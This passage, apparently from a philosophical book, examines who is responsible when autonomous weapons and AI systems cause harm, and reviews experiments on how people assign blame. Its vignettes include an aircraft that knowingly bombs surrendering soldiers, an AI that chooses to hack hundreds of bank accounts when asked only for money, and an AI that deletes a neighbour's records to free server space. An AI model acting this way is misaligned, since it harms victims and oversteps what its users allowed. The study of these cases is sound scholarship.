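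Many current language models stop learning before their release, but their makers still can't foresee everything they will do, as the false police tip showed. The greater difficulty for Matthias is that someone can foresee a kind of mistake without foreseeing the particular one. In another of his examples, an office lift that learns from traffic leaves an executive waiting for half an hour. The manufacturer could have known that such a lift would sometimes leave somebody waiting, even though it couldn't have known who or when. Matthias replies that statistics don't guarantee that a machine won't err, so they don't settle who is responsible. But we hold a drunk driver responsible because she knew the risk, even though she didn't know whom she would hit.

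### The officer who accepts the risk

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich makes a similar point about the commander. As Oimann and Tollon explain in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* (2025), he argues that a commander who can't control whether an autonomous weapon causes a particular harm can still control the risk of that harm, and that this is enough to make her responsible.

Suppose that each mission carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of an unlawful attack, independently of the others. If the officer orders 500 missions, the chance of at least one such attack is

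1 − 0.999^500 ≈ 0.39

If she orders 250 missions, she nearly halves the chance that any of them will go wrong, to about 0.22, even though she can't tell which one it would be.

This reply assumes that she knew the risk or should have known it. For a new weapon, there may be no reliable estimate of that risk, though sending it into battle without trying to get one could be reckless. The reply also assumes that whoever controls a risk is responsible for whatever results. If the risk was unreasonable, she is to blame for taking it, but that is different from ordering a massacre. If the risk was reasonable, she did nothing wrong, even though the aircraft killed prisoners on purpose.

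### Sharing responsibility or taking it on

In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2015) use the comparison with child soldiers against Sparrow. Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army abducted children in central Africa, armed them and led them into attacks. Nobody doubts that Kony is responsible for the killings those children carried out. Simpson and Müller conclude that anyone who gives a weapon to someone who isn't competent to use it is responsible for the results, whether the recipient is a child or a nearly autonomous robot.

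Simpson and Müller accept that a real responsibility gap can arise elsewhere. In 1993, two ten-year-old boys in England abducted and murdered a toddler, James Bulger. Simpson and Müller think nobody was fully responsible if the boys' parents couldn't have foreseen this. An autonomous weapon is different because someone sends it out to fight, and nobody had armed the boys or sent them out to do so. This is a good answer to Sparrow's claim that the machine's autonomy removes the officer's responsibility, because it locates the officer's fault in the decision to deploy the machine.

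Simpson and Müller divide the duties for less autonomous weapons the way engineers and officials divide them for bridges. Regulators decide how reliable the weapon has to be, engineers build it to that standard, and commanders use it only in the conditions it was designed for. Each is to blame for deaths that result from their own failure. If they all did their duty, this division leaves nobody to blame.

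Someone could also agree beforehand to answer for the weapon. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens propose that a person of high standing could do this, even without any other causal link to what it does. Other philosophers argue that computing professionals have a duty to take responsibility for the systems they design, including harms that aren't their fault.

These proposals assume that people can take on responsibility as they take on a debt. That is plausible for the duties to pay compensation, explain what happened and prevent a repetition. It is much less plausible for guilt, since a man who volunteers to serve a murderer's sentence doesn't become guilty of the murder. The officer could no longer call the arrangement unfair to her, because she agreed to it. The relatives of the dead soldiers would learn who had promised to answer for the weapon, but that may not tell them who decided to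 kill the soldiers.

### Gaps worth accepting

If a bridge collapses in a flood that engineers expect once in 300 years, it may be nobody's fault, because a stronger bridge would have used resources that could do more good elsewhere. Simpson and Müller think that some deaths caused by autonomous weapons could also be nobody's fault, provided the weapons expose civilians to less risk than an all-human army would and the risk is as low as the technology allows.

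Lowering the total number of deaths isn't enough by itself. Simpson and Müller adapt an example from the philosopher James Lenman, in which 20 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, so about 40 will die. One policy cuts the expected deaths to 11 but makes the risk five times as high for a million people. Another cuts them to 10 by removing the risk for half the population and halving it for the rest. The first policy sacrifices some people for others, while the second leaves nobody worse off. Autonomous weapons could resemble the second if they took one side's soldiers out of danger and also made the other side's civilians safer.

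The comparison assumes that the alternative is the same war with human soldiers. If governments fight more wars because fewer of their own soldiers die, civilians could be in more danger even though each attack is more accurate.

Simpson and Müller also treat the deaths as malfunctions, and they limit their reply to machines whose goals people have fixed. Sparrow's aircraft knew the soldiers wanted to surrender and attacked them anyway, so it didn't malfunction in that way. If human pilots murdered prisoners only very rarely, we might decide to keep an air force, but we would still put the guilty pilots on trial. A low error rate can justify using a weapon without settling whether anyone is to blame for what it does. Treating the bombing like a bridge collapse therefore makes sense only if the aircraft isn't something we could blame.

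### What blame requires

Matthias uses the usual conditions for blame, knowledge and control. A nurse who gives a patient a poisoned drink isn't to blame if she couldn't have known about the poison. A man who hits someone during an epileptic seizure isn't to blame either, because he couldn't control his arm.

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza developed the best-known account of the control that blame requires. In their 1998 book, which includes the chapter *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, they say that a person has this control when her action comes from her own reasons-responsive mechanism. A mechanism is a way of producing behaviour, such as deliberation or a reflex. It is reasons-responsive if it can recognise reasons, including some moral ones, in a pattern that makes sense, and if it would act on a reason to do otherwise in at least some circumstances.

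On this account, a person can be responsible even if she couldn't have done anything else. In one thought experiment, a surgeon has secretly put a device in a man's brain that will make him shoot his rival if he starts to hesitate. The man shoots without hesitating, so the device does nothing. He couldn't have avoided shooting, but he is responsible because his own deliberation, which responds to reasons, produced the shot.

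We could apply the same account to Sparrow's aircraft by changing the facts it has to consider. If it spares the soldiers when a friendly unit can guard them, it responds to the burden of holding prisoners. If it bombs them no matter how clearly they surrender, it doesn't respond to the reason that makes the attack wrong, so it would not be responsible, however well it planned. An aircraft that normally respected surrender but ignored it this time would be harder to excuse, since it would resemble a soldier who knows the attack is wrong.

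The weapon would still have to own the mechanism. For Fischer and Ravizza, this involves seeing oneself as the source of one's actions and as a fair target for other people's reactions to them. That requires much more than recording "I attacked" in a flight log.

Strawson's *Freedom and Resentment* (1962) starts from those reactions. If someone treads on your hand, it hurts as much whether he did it by accident or out of contempt, but you resent it only in the second case. Strawson calls resentment, gratitude and similar feelings reactive attitudes, because they are reactions to the goodwill or ill will people show us. He thinks holding people responsible consists largely of being ready to feel this way about them.

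Some excuses make resentment inappropriate because of what happened, for example that the person tripped. Others do so because of what the person is like, and the Open University's teaching material on Strawson's essay gives children and addicts as examples. When we excuse someone for this second kind of reason, we take what Strawson calls the objective attitude and think about how to manage, treat or train them. An air force that responds to the bombing by retraining the aircraft's software is taking this attitude.

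Oimann and Tollon use Strawson to explain why philosophers disagree about responsibility gaps. Some philosophers think that whether someone *is* responsible depends on her capacities, and that we should hold her responsible only if she has the right ones. Oimann and Tollon put both Sparrow and Himmelreich in this group. Followers of Strawson think our practice of *holding* people responsible comes first. Oimann and Tollon found nobody in the second group who believes that responsibility gaps exist. This makes sense because people can adapt a practice to new machines.

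A practice of blame can be mistaken, though, as the medieval trials of pigs were. Defenders of Strawson's approach usually answer that resentment also has to be *fitting*. But it is hard to explain why resenting a pig isn't fitting without mentioning what pigs can't understand, so capacities matter on this view too. Because people's practices can be mistaken, finding out whom they blame when a machine does harm would not show whom they should blame.

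### Punishing an aircraft

Sparrow considers docking a guilty machine's wages, if it earned any, restricting its movements, sending shocks through its damage sensors, or destroying it. Sparrow thinks that none of these would be punishment unless the machine suffered in a way that could move us to pity. We would also have to feel, if we later found that another aircraft had dropped the bomb, that we had wronged the machine we had punished and owed it something.

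A machine that could suffer like this would have the same moral claims on us as a human soldier. Armies want autonomous weapons partly to avoid losing soldiers, and sending such a machine to war would defeat that purpose. Sparrow doubts that anyone will ever build one.

Sparrow's argument is weakest in its step from punishment to responsibility. He requires only that punishment be conceivable, so criminals who die before trial are not counterexamples. But Strawson's account suggests a different condition for responsibility. Resentment expresses a demand that others treat us with some regard, and it makes sense to address that demand only to something that could understand and meet it. Understanding and the capacity to suffer may go together, but whether they do is part of the dispute about whether moral agents must be conscious, and Sparrow doesn't argue here that they do.

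Having nobody to punish for a harm is a problem even if somebody is responsible for it. John Danaher uses the term "retribution gap" for cases where people want to punish somebody for a harm but there is no suitable target. Steven Kraaijeveld replies that this desire is a poor guide to who deserves punishment. The relatives in Sparrow's argument are also entitled to an account of why the soldiers died. A machine could perhaps provide one without suffering, although when language models give reasons for an answer, they often leave out what really influenced it.

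### Free will without mystery

Many people would say that a machine can't be to blame because it never really chooses. List disagrees. On his account, a system has free will if it meets three conditions:

- **Intentional agency.** It acts towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- **Alternative possibilities.** It has more than one course of action open to it.
- **Causal control.** Those states make the difference to what it does. Without the relevant state it would not have acted as it did, and with that state it would have acted the same way in similar circumstances.

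As with the chess computer, List decides whether a system meets them by asking what best explains its behaviour. His example is a military drone that watches a coastline for long periods and responds flexibly to threats nobody defined in advance. Sparrow's aircraft plausibly qualifies too. It could have bombed the soldiers or held its fire, and it would have held its fire if it hadn't wanted to avoid guarding them.

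List doesn't conclude that such a machine is responsible, because responsibility also requires moral cognition. He thinks great apes probably have free will in this sense but largely lack moral cognition. The aircraft could likewise have chosen freely to bomb the soldiers and still not be to blame.

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, denies that language models choose at all. Keshet, an engineer at the Technion in Israel, argues roughly as follows:

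1. Only an agent that can bear commitments can be morally responsible.
2. Such an agent must have states that mean something to the agent itself, and must be able to take its actions as its own.
3. An agency of this kind is the free will that matters for responsibility.
4. Language models have neither of the features in step 2.
5. So they are not morally responsible for anything.

A person who makes a promise understands what she has committed to do, and can later admit that she broke it. Keshet thinks that a language model only turns text into probabilities for the next word, and that picking a word from those probabilities involves no commitment to it.

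### A choice between three words

Suppose that a model is advising soldiers who have met the surrendering column. It has written "The patrol should", and the possible next words are "wait", "advance" and "fire". From the text so far, the network computes a score for each, say 2, 1 and 0. It then turns each score sᵢ into a probability:

pᵢ = e^(sᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(sⱼ/T)

T is a setting called the temperature, and a lower temperature favours the word with the highest score. The table gives the results for four common ways of picking a word.

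| Word | Score | Sampling, T = 1 | Sampling, T = 0.5 | Top two words only, T = 1 | Always the top word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wait | 2 | 66.5% | 86.7% | 73.1% | 100% |
| advance | 1 | 24.5% | 11.7% | 26.9% | 0% |
| fire | 0 | 9.0% | 1.6% | 0% | 0% |

To sample at a temperature of 1, the software draws a random number between 0 and 1. It writes "wait" if the number is below 0.665, "advance" if it is between 0.665 and 0.910, and "fire" if it is higher. So a draw of 0.5 produces "wait" and a draw of 0.95 produces "fire", although the network computed the same probabilities in both cases.

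Keshet is right that the random draw isn't a choice. The draw is also a problem for List's third condition, though not for his second. If the model writes "fire" after a draw of 0.95, the same internal state would have led to "wait" about two times in three, so that state didn't control the outcome in List's sense. The problem is smaller when the model writes a long plan before it acts. A random draw may settle an early word, but the resulting plan can still control what the system does.

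### The same model without the dice

In the last column, called greedy decoding, the model always picks the word with the highest score, so the same text always produces the same answer. Keshet doesn't think that removing sampling in this way lets the model choose. He lists greedy decoding among the methods his argument covers, and says that free will doesn't depend on whether an action was determined. The title of his paper is therefore true but doesn't establish his conclusion. His argument depends on the claim that the model's states mean nothing to it and that it doesn't own what it writes.

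List also has to explain how a deterministic model could have alternatives. He says that what is possible depends on the level of description. For example, a model might answer "wait" to a report that says "men", and "advance" to a report of the same scene that says "troops" instead. Given the exact text, only one answer is possible. But if we describe only what the model believes and wants, the two cases are the same, and either answer could follow.

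This shows that a deterministic program can have more than one possible next step at a higher level of description, but a tossed coin can too. List would answer that we don't explain coins as agents weighing their options. He also says that explaining something as an intentional agent already assumes that it has options, so his second condition adds little to the first. A model whose advice depends on whether the report uses "men" or "troops" has poor causal control. It would do better on List's account if its advice changed only when the report described the soldiers as surrendering or attacking.

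Keshet's case against ownership is weaker than his point about sampling. It rests partly on how models learn to predict the next word, and he says training uses no sampling. That is true of the first stage, but in reinforcement learning a model samples its own outputs and changes according to the rewards they receive. He also says there is no evidence that models attribute actions to themselves. The experiments in which researchers insert words into a model's output are weak evidence that models do, but recognising a sentence as one's own is much less than being bound by it.

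His most useful example is a model that says people should keep their promises and then justifies breaking them in another conversation. People do this too, but we can confront them with what they said, and some then change their behaviour. Researchers could check whether a model that has taken a position sticks to it under pressure, and whether it corrects itself when someone points out a lapse. Keshet would call even a perfect result a simulation of commitment. List would count it as evidence of real commitment if treating the model as committed best explained what it did.

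Neither of them gives us grounds to put Sparrow's aircraft on trial. The three-word example also supports Himmelreich's point about risk. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 cuts the chance of "fire" from 9 per cent to 1.6 per cent, and greedy decoding cuts it to zero, without any change in the network. Someone chooses the setting, so if a model with these scores wrote "fire" because of an unlucky draw, whoever had allowed a 9 per cent chance of that word would bear considerable responsibility.

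## An AI that hacks bank accounts and whom people blame

In psychologists' experiments, many people were quite willing to blame a machine, although Sparrow thinks people typically balk at the idea that a machine could be morally responsible. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, told 50 people about a man called Henry Brown, who asks a popular AI system to "generate money quickly" without mentioning banks or crime. The AI considers various options, decides that hacking is the best one, and breaks into hundreds of bank accounts. The bank and its clients lose millions of dollars.

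Participants rated Brown and the AI separately on scales from 0 to 100, so the two ratings didn't have to add up to a fixed total. Average blame was 78.4 for the AI and 45 for Brown. People also saw the AI as more of a cause of the losses (80.4 against 42.2) and as better able to foresee them (67.9 against 38.1).

The AI in this story commits a crime, while Brown only makes a vague request. The AI also acts last, and people tend to see whoever acted closest to a harm as its cause. So we can't conclude from this story that people judge machines more harshly than humans. Carro and Lagnado changed who did what to separate the effects of these differences.

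### Who chose the crime

About 160 new participants each read one of three versions. In one, Brown tells the AI to get the money by breaking into accounts at the bank. Participants blamed Brown more than the AI, with average ratings of 86.7 and 47.4, which reversed the earlier result even though the AI still did the hacking. In another, Brown asks only for money, and average blame was 49.7 for him and 73.7 for the AI. In the third, Brown tells the AI only that he hopes to fund a political campaign, and the AI decides by itself to gather money and influence. The ratings were almost the same as when he asked for money, at 49.4 for Brown and 73.2 for the AI.

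So blame depended heavily on who chose the crime, but not detectably on who chose the goal behind it. The story calls Brown "malicious" only in the version where he orders the hacking, and that word may have added to his blame and accounted for a little of the reversal. It is also strange that a man who only talked about his ambitions received about half the maximum blame, perhaps because some participants choose the middle of a scale when they have no definite opinion.

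In another experiment, with 160 people, the AI gives the instructions and Brown does the hacking. Comparing this with the earlier stories shows how much people blame a human and an AI for doing the same thing.

| What the agent did | Blame if human | Blame if AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered the hacking | 87 | 57 |
| Hacked because it was told to | 87 | 47 |
| Asked only for money | 50 | 26 |
| Chose to hack when asked only for money | 94 | 74 |

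The human received more blame in every row. The gap was largest (40 points) for following an order to hack and smallest (20 points) for choosing to hack. People seem to partly excuse a machine, but not a man, for following orders, presumably because they think the man could have refused. Some of the difference may come from the stories, since an AI that orders a man to rob a bank so that it can run its own political campaign is hard to take seriously.

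Carro and Lagnado also added the system's developer to the story. In the version where Brown orders the hacking, the developer had learned from tests that the AI could suggest attacks on banks, and released it anyway to beat competitors. Blame ratings were 87.5 for Brown, 77.8 for the developer and 49.2 for the AI. In the version where Brown asks only for money, the developer had failed to test the system properly, and Brown went shopping and left the AI unsupervised. Brown's ratings were significantly lower than in the story without a developer, even though he could also be blamed for leaving the AI alone. The AI's ratings hardly changed.

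People also blamed Brown less when Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. His average blame dropped from 49.7 to 28.2, and his actions couldn't explain the drop, since he had again asked only for money. A lawyer defending a user might therefore benefit from describing the AI's parts in more detail.

Carro and Lagnado think their results count against the idea of a responsibility gap, because participants still held humans causally responsible. But the participants' judgements don't close the gap, because they may be unfair.

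### The path to blame

The most influential account of how people arrive at such judgements is the path model, which Bertram Malle developed with Steve Guglielmo and Andrew Monroe. It builds on Malle's earlier research into what people mean by "intentionally". As Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2012) set it out in a flow chart, a person who notices that something bad has happened asks a series of questions:

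1. Did an agent cause it? If not, there is nobody to blame.
2. Did the agent bring it about intentionally?
3. If so, what were the agent's reasons? A good reason reduces the blame.
4. If not, did the agent have a duty to prevent it?
5. If the agent had that duty, could it have prevented the harm, given what it knew and was able to do?

A surgeon and a mugger may both cut someone intentionally, but only the surgeon has a good reason. If a babysitter falls asleep and a child gets hurt, she didn't intend the injury, so her blame depends on her duty to watch the child and on whether she could have stayed awake.

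The model fits the hacking stories fairly well. When Brown orders the crime, he intends it and has no good reason for it. When he asks only for money, he doesn't intend the hacking, so his blame depends on whether he should have supervised the AI and could have foreseen what it would do. The AI intends the hacking if it chose to do it, and has an excuse of sorts if it was obeying Brown. Stafford (2015) points out in *Persuasive blame and third party blame* that blame in this model always targets an agent, so anyone who reasons this way and blames the AI has already treated it as an agent.

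Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014) set out the full theory in *A Theory of Blame*. Spellman and a co-author argue in a reply, *Blame, Cause, and Counterfactuals*, that the process may run in both directions and repeat. Someone who already wants to blame the AI might think harder about how things would have gone without it, and then see it as more of a cause. Carro and Lagnado's participants gave all their ratings after reading the finished story, so the averages can't show which judgement came first.

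### When jurors can't blame the machine

An AI system can't pay damages in court because the law doesn't count it as a person. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) investigated how people reassign the machine's share of the fault when they have to give it to somebody else. They asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in two of four invented lawsuits, all about accidental harm. In one, a restaurant owner asks an AI to fix his slow website, and it deletes his neighbour's business records to free up space on their shared server.

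The jurors first divided 100 per cent of the fault between the victim, the user, the AI and the company that deployed it. Of the 190 people whose answers to both cases passed an attention check, 69 (36 per cent) gave the AI some fault in at least one case. Jurors blamed the AI more often where the company had helped cause the harm. They gave it some fault in 37 per cent of judgements about the deleted records, but in only 9.5 per cent of those about a diet plan that came with a proper warning. One juror gave the AI 65 per cent of the fault for the deletion because it hadn't checked with anyone. Another gave it 35 per cent but added that the AI could delete files only if the company's settings allowed it.

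Nguyen and colleagues also used the answers to test the path model, and found that it predicts fairly well which party gets more blame but poorly how much each gets. They ranked the victim, user and company using each juror's views about cause, intention, duty and capacity. When both parties in a pair had caused the harm unintentionally, the higher-ranked one received at least as much fault in 84 per cent of cases, compared with 58 per cent when the researchers shuffled the shares at random. When two parties had identical profiles, their shares were within 10 points of each other in only 37 per cent of pairs, compared with 27 per cent by chance.

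Next, Nguyen and colleagues told the jurors that the AI couldn't bear any fault and asked them to divide the fault again. In many cases some of the AI's share moved to the victim or the user, which the researchers call blame leakage. They estimate that this happened in 73 or 27 per cent of the judgements that had blamed the AI, depending on where one thinks its share should have gone.

Three jurors in a case about a leaked manuscript illustrate the difference. An author had sent his unpublished novel to an editor, who uploaded it to an AI system, and the system later reproduced parts of it for strangers. All three first assigned 10 per cent of the fault to the author, 40 per cent to the company, 35 per cent to the editor and 15 per cent to the AI. The table gives their second answers, after the two standards of comparison.

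| | Author | Company | Editor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard 1: company takes all of the AI's share | 10% | 55% | 35% |
| Standard 2: everyone's share grows in proportion | 11.8% | 47.1% | 41.2% |
| Juror A | 10% | 55% | 35% |
| Juror B | 12% | 47% | 41% |
| Juror C | 25% | 30% | 45% |

The proportional figures come from dividing each original share by 0.85, the fraction of the fault that didn't belong to the AI. Juror A leaks nothing to the author or editor if the company should take the AI's whole share. Juror B leaks 8 points by that standard but nothing by the proportional one, apart from rounding. Juror C leaks by both. Across all the cases, blame leaked in 71 of 97 judgements if the company should absorb everything, and in 26 of 95 if the shares should grow in proportion. (The proportional calculation is impossible for the two judgements that had given the AI all the fault.)

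The higher figure depends on the assumption that the company should answer for the AI as an employer answers for an employee. This is a reasonable legal rule, but a juror who thinks the AI acted outside the company's control can reject it without being mistaken. The lower figure is better evidence that removing the AI changed how jurors compared the humans. But Nguyen and colleagues told every juror that the AI couldn't bear fault, so they had no comparison group to show how many jurors would have changed their answers anyway on a second look.

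The victim, an author, lost a book deal worth $100,000. Under a rule that reduces damages by the victim's share of the fault, he could recover $90,000 based on Juror C's first answer but only $75,000 based on the second, though his conduct had not changed.

### A robot with a guilty mind

Neither experiment compares a machine with a person who does the same thing in the same circumstances. *Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021) came closer. Its 513 participants read about Jarvis, who manages a farm's potato fields and uses a fertilizer that pollutes the groundwater. In different versions of the story, Jarvis was a human employee, a company, or a robot that could make its own decisions. Jarvis either knew about the pollution or didn't, and the pollution either made many people ill or harmed nobody because heavy rain diluted it.

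People's judgments depended most on whether Jarvis knew about the pollution. They judged the action about equally wrong whoever Jarvis was, and credited the robot with roughly as much knowledge, and as much desire to pollute, as the human. Stuart and Kneer also offered more cautious descriptions, such as that Jarvis "had information" about the pollution, but people were no more inclined to prefer these for the robot than for the human. Stuart and Kneer conclude that people meant it literally when they said the robot knew. That conclusion seems too strong, because participants could agree with every description at once, so someone speaking loosely had no reason to reject "knew".

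When people fell ill, participants blamed the robot less than the human or the company. If the robot knew about the pollution, participants even blamed it less when people fell ill than when nobody did, which Stuart and Kneer call the inverse outcome effect. They suggest that once there are real victims, people want a human who can answer for the harm, and so are less willing to blame a robot. This is plausible and fits Carro and Lagnado's finding that humans receive more blame in the same role. But the evidence that harm lowered the robot's blame is weak (p = 0.047), and it was even weaker when the robot didn't know about the pollution.

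Wording may also affect whether people see a machine as responsible. Petersen and Almor (2025), in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, gave 122 students a story about "Dr. A.I.", a medical chatbot whose advice put several people in hospital and killed one. Some students read that Dr. A.I. "made an error when it recommended" a dangerous home cure. Others read a version in which Dr. A.I. generated the recommendation but was described throughout as the company's instrument.

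On average, students held the AI about equally responsible whether the story presented it as an agent (49.9 out of 100) or as an instrument (49.1). Petersen and Almor did find that students with little experience of AI held it more responsible when it was the agent. They also report that presenting the AI as an agent made students hold the company less responsible. That result depends on a statistical model that takes experience into account, and the company's simple average was slightly higher when the AI was the agent, at 72.1 against 69.3. The study is a reason to watch how companies describe their products, but it is not strong evidence that grammar alone can shift blame away from them.

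### Why the results for driverless cars conflict

Research on cars seems mixed on whether people blame the machine more than the human. *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) found that people blamed automated vehicles more than human drivers, however difficult the situation was. But according to Nguyen and colleagues, Edmond Awad and others found in 2020 that people blamed the automated system less when it shared the driving with a human and both made mistakes. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* reports that people hold such drivers responsible even for crashes they couldn't reasonably have avoided.

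Part of the conflict arises because the studies compared different things. Franklin and colleagues compared a machine with a human in the same position. In the studies of shared driving, the human and the machine are in the same car, and people may think it is the human's job to step in. People can therefore, without contradiction, blame a machine that drives alone more than they would blame a human driver, and blame it less than its human partner when the two drive together. Carro and Lagnado's first result also compares two parties in different roles, the AI and its user. When the AI and a human had the same role, people blamed the AI less.

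How much control the machine has also matters, but people can hold it partly responsible even when it has little. Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023), in *Intelligence brings responsibility*, studied an assistant that only warns the driver, by voice or by vibrating the steering wheel. On a scale from −100 to 100, people rated the assistant 47 points more responsible for a crash if it had been active than if it had been inactive, and the driver 28 points less. They still held the driver far more responsible than the assistant, which they called a tool. When the story described an ordinary warning device instead of an AI, people no longer shared responsibility between the device and the driver in this way.

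These differences don't explain everything, because Stuart and Kneer also put a human and a machine in the same position, and their robot received less blame when harm occurred. One possible explanation is that people expect automated cars to avoid accidents better than humans do, which would raise the cars' blame at the last step of the path model. People may also sympathise with a human driver who makes a mistake. Skill matters less when an act is deliberate, and people may doubt that a machine could freely have done otherwise. But this explanation is also incomplete, because the farm robot received less blame even when it didn't know about the pollution.

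The difference between acting and failing to act may matter too. In several experiments that Stuart and Kneer review, a runaway trolley could be diverted so that it would kill one person instead of several. Participants tended to blame humans more than robots for diverting it, but robots more than humans for doing nothing. Studies of different accidents may seem to contradict each other, so a fair test of these explanations would use one set of stories, ask everyone the same question, and vary the agent, its control, its knowledge, and whether it acts.

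### From blame to desert

In all these experiments, the researchers tell participants what the machine was like. In Carro and Lagnado's story, the AI "took the initiative" and made its decision autonomously, and Stuart and Kneer's robot can make its own decisions. People often dispute whether a real system does such things, as they did with the false police tip. The ratings show how people respond to a machine that chooses to commit a crime, but some participants might doubt that description in a news report or at a trial.

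The participants were mostly online volunteers or students in the United States and Britain, and Nguyen and colleagues recruited only people with at least a bachelor's degree. None of the participants had lost money or had to defend a verdict to other jurors. The average rating of Dr. A.I.'s responsibility, about 49, also hides disagreement, because the most common ratings were 0, 50 and 100. Some people thought Dr. A.I. wasn't responsible at all, and others thought it was completely responsible.

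Someone who gives an AI a high rating for responsibility may mean only that it caused the harm. Studies that ask about blame avoid some of this ambiguity, but a participant who thinks the machine malfunctioned may have no way to say so except by blaming it.

Even a perfect measurement of how much people blame a machine wouldn't show that it deserves blame. Brink and Nelkin (2024) point out that someone can be blameworthy even if it would be wrong to blame her, for instance because the person blaming her is guilty of the same thing. People also blame things that aren't blameworthy, as in the medieval trials of pigs. Stuart and Kneer accept that their results don't settle whether it is proper to blame machines. They think the results matter anyway, partly because a widespread habit of blaming machines would eventually have moral and legal effects. The mock jurors' judgments suggest one such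 effect, since some of the blame they had given to the AI ended up with the person it had harmed.

The research does clarify what people think they are doing when they blame a machine. According to the path model, they blame an agent for intentional harm because they think it intended the harm and had no good reason. If the hacking AI had no intentions, participants who blamed it for choosing the crime were wrong by their own standards. If it did have intentions, many philosophers would still not consider it blameworthy unless it could recognise that robbing people is wrong and act on that. Carro and Lagnado didn't ask their participants about this ability. Those who blamed the AI may have assumed it had the ability, or may have thought that a machine clever enough to rob a bank could be blamed without it.

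## A company, a team of AI agents and agency in groups

Readers of Stuart and Kneer's story about polluted groundwater blamed a company more than a robot when the pollution made people ill, though a company has no brain. A company does have directors and staff, who have minds, and rules for turning their judgements into decisions. The British philosopher Anthony Quinton thought that talk of what a group believes or wants is a metaphor. On his view, saying that the working class is determined to resist a law means only that all or most workers are determined to resist it.

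Many philosophers now think that Quinton was wrong about well-organised groups. Christian List and Philip Pettit argued this in their 2011 book *Group Agency*. List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, restates their three conditions for being an intentional agent:

- **Representation.** It has states that represent how things are, which serve as its beliefs.
- **Motivation.** It has states that represent how it would like things to be, which serve as its goals or desires.
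- **Action.** It can respond to information from its surroundings and act on them, in pursuit of its goals and in line with its beliefs.

A company can meet all three conditions without a brain. A bank's forecasts represent the housing market, its board adopts a target for lending, and its branches change their terms when the forecasts change. But List says that even a thermostat can be interpreted as meeting the conditions, so he needs a further reason to think that talk of a company's beliefs is more than a convenience. As with machines, he appeals to what best explains a company's behaviour. He says that social scientists can't explain what some organisations do without treating them as agents. Economists, for instance, explain a firm's prices by its pursuit of profit and its beliefs about the market. Theorists of international relations explained the Cold War by treating the United States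 and the Soviet Union as rational players.

Social scientists probably don't always need such explanations. Economists can also explain a firm's behaviour by the incentives of its managers, who may care more about their bonuses than about profit. Where that works as well, they don't need to appeal to the firm's own goals. List's claim is more plausible for an organisation that keeps pursuing the same aim as its staff change. If a company raises its prices whenever its costs rise, whoever the finance director is, an explanation based only on the current director leaves out this pattern, just as Dennett's Martians missed the pattern in the stockbroker's behaviour.

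Most groups don't qualify as agents. A crowd of pedestrians has no goals as a crowd. Two people carrying a sofa share an intention, but List doesn't count the pair as an agent in its own right.

### Three directors and a leaking plant

List and Pettit also argue that a group's views can differ from those of its members. Suppose a company has a rule to close a plant if and only if the plant is leaking a chemical and the chemical is dangerous. The company's three directors disagree about the facts.

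| | Is the plant leaking? | Is the chemical dangerous? | Should the plant close? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director's views are consistent, but the three majority views conflict when taken together. If the company adopts all three, it holds that the plant is leaking a dangerous chemical, that the company closes such plants, and that this plant should stay open.

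The company can escape the contradiction in two ways, but both leave it with a view that most of its directors reject. If it votes only on the two factual questions and derives the conclusion from the answers, it closes the plant, although two of the three directors think it should stay open. If it votes only on the conclusion, it keeps the plant open, but then it has to deny either that the plant is leaking or that the chemical is dangerous, and a majority accepts each of those claims.

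The conflict arises in 6 of the 64 possible combinations of answers, or about 9 per cent of the time if each director is equally likely to answer yes or no to each factual question, independently of everything else. List reports a general result that no democratic group can be sure of staying consistent if it always follows the majority on every one of several connected questions.

With three premises, a group can reach a conclusion that every member rejects. In List's version, a court must find a defendant liable if he did a certain act, his contract prohibited it, and the contract was valid. Each of the three judges accepts two of these claims and rejects a different one, so each thinks he isn't liable. But every claim has a majority of two to one, so if the court votes on the claims and derives its verdict from the results, it finds him liable.

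This is a good answer to Quinton, because "the court thinks he is liable" can't mean that most of the judges think so. But the court's view still depends on the judges, since the same answers, run through the same procedure, always produce the same verdict. List accepts that a group's attitudes depend on its members' attitudes taken as a whole. The example also doesn't show by itself that the verdict is a belief, because a spreadsheet could apply the same procedure. Whether the court believes anything still depends on whether it meets the three conditions for agency.

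### Blaming a company

In 1987 the car ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel, and almost 200 people died. An inquiry found that the company running it had very poor safety standards, but nobody bore legal responsibility in proportion to the harm. Pettit uses the case to argue that the company itself was a proper target of blame.

Being an intentional agent isn't enough for that, since many animals are intentional agents too. List, building on his work with Pettit, requires three more things of anything we hold responsible:

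- **Moral agency.** It can judge whether its options are right or wrong, and those judgements can guide what it does.
- **Information.** It has the information it needs to make these judgements, or could reasonably get it.
- **Control.** It is free to choose between its options, in much the sense that List requires for free will.

A company with an ethics committee that can stop a project arguably meets the first condition. Outsiders can raise moral objections with the company and get reasons in reply, which Pettit calls being "conversable".

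One objection is that only the members act. A company can't sail a ship or sign a contract unless some person does it, so the responsibility should belong to those people. List replies that a woman's muscles and visual cortex contribute to everything she does, but she is the agent and they are not. The comparison is imperfect because an employee, unlike a muscle, can refuse an order. List adds that even if some small agent did the work of the woman's cerebellum, her actions would still be hers. That may be right, but it doesn't excuse the small agent if it knew what it was helping her do.

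List also holds the members responsible so far as they knowingly carried out the group's decision, authorised it, or designed the organisation that made it. But he claims that their shares of responsibility need not add up to the whole. If a board votes nine to two for a reckless plan, each director who voted for it can truthfully say that it would have passed anyway. List thinks a better test of individual responsibility could deal with this, such as whether a vote was a necessary part of some set of votes sufficient for the result. The court example is harder, because none of the judges supported the verdict.

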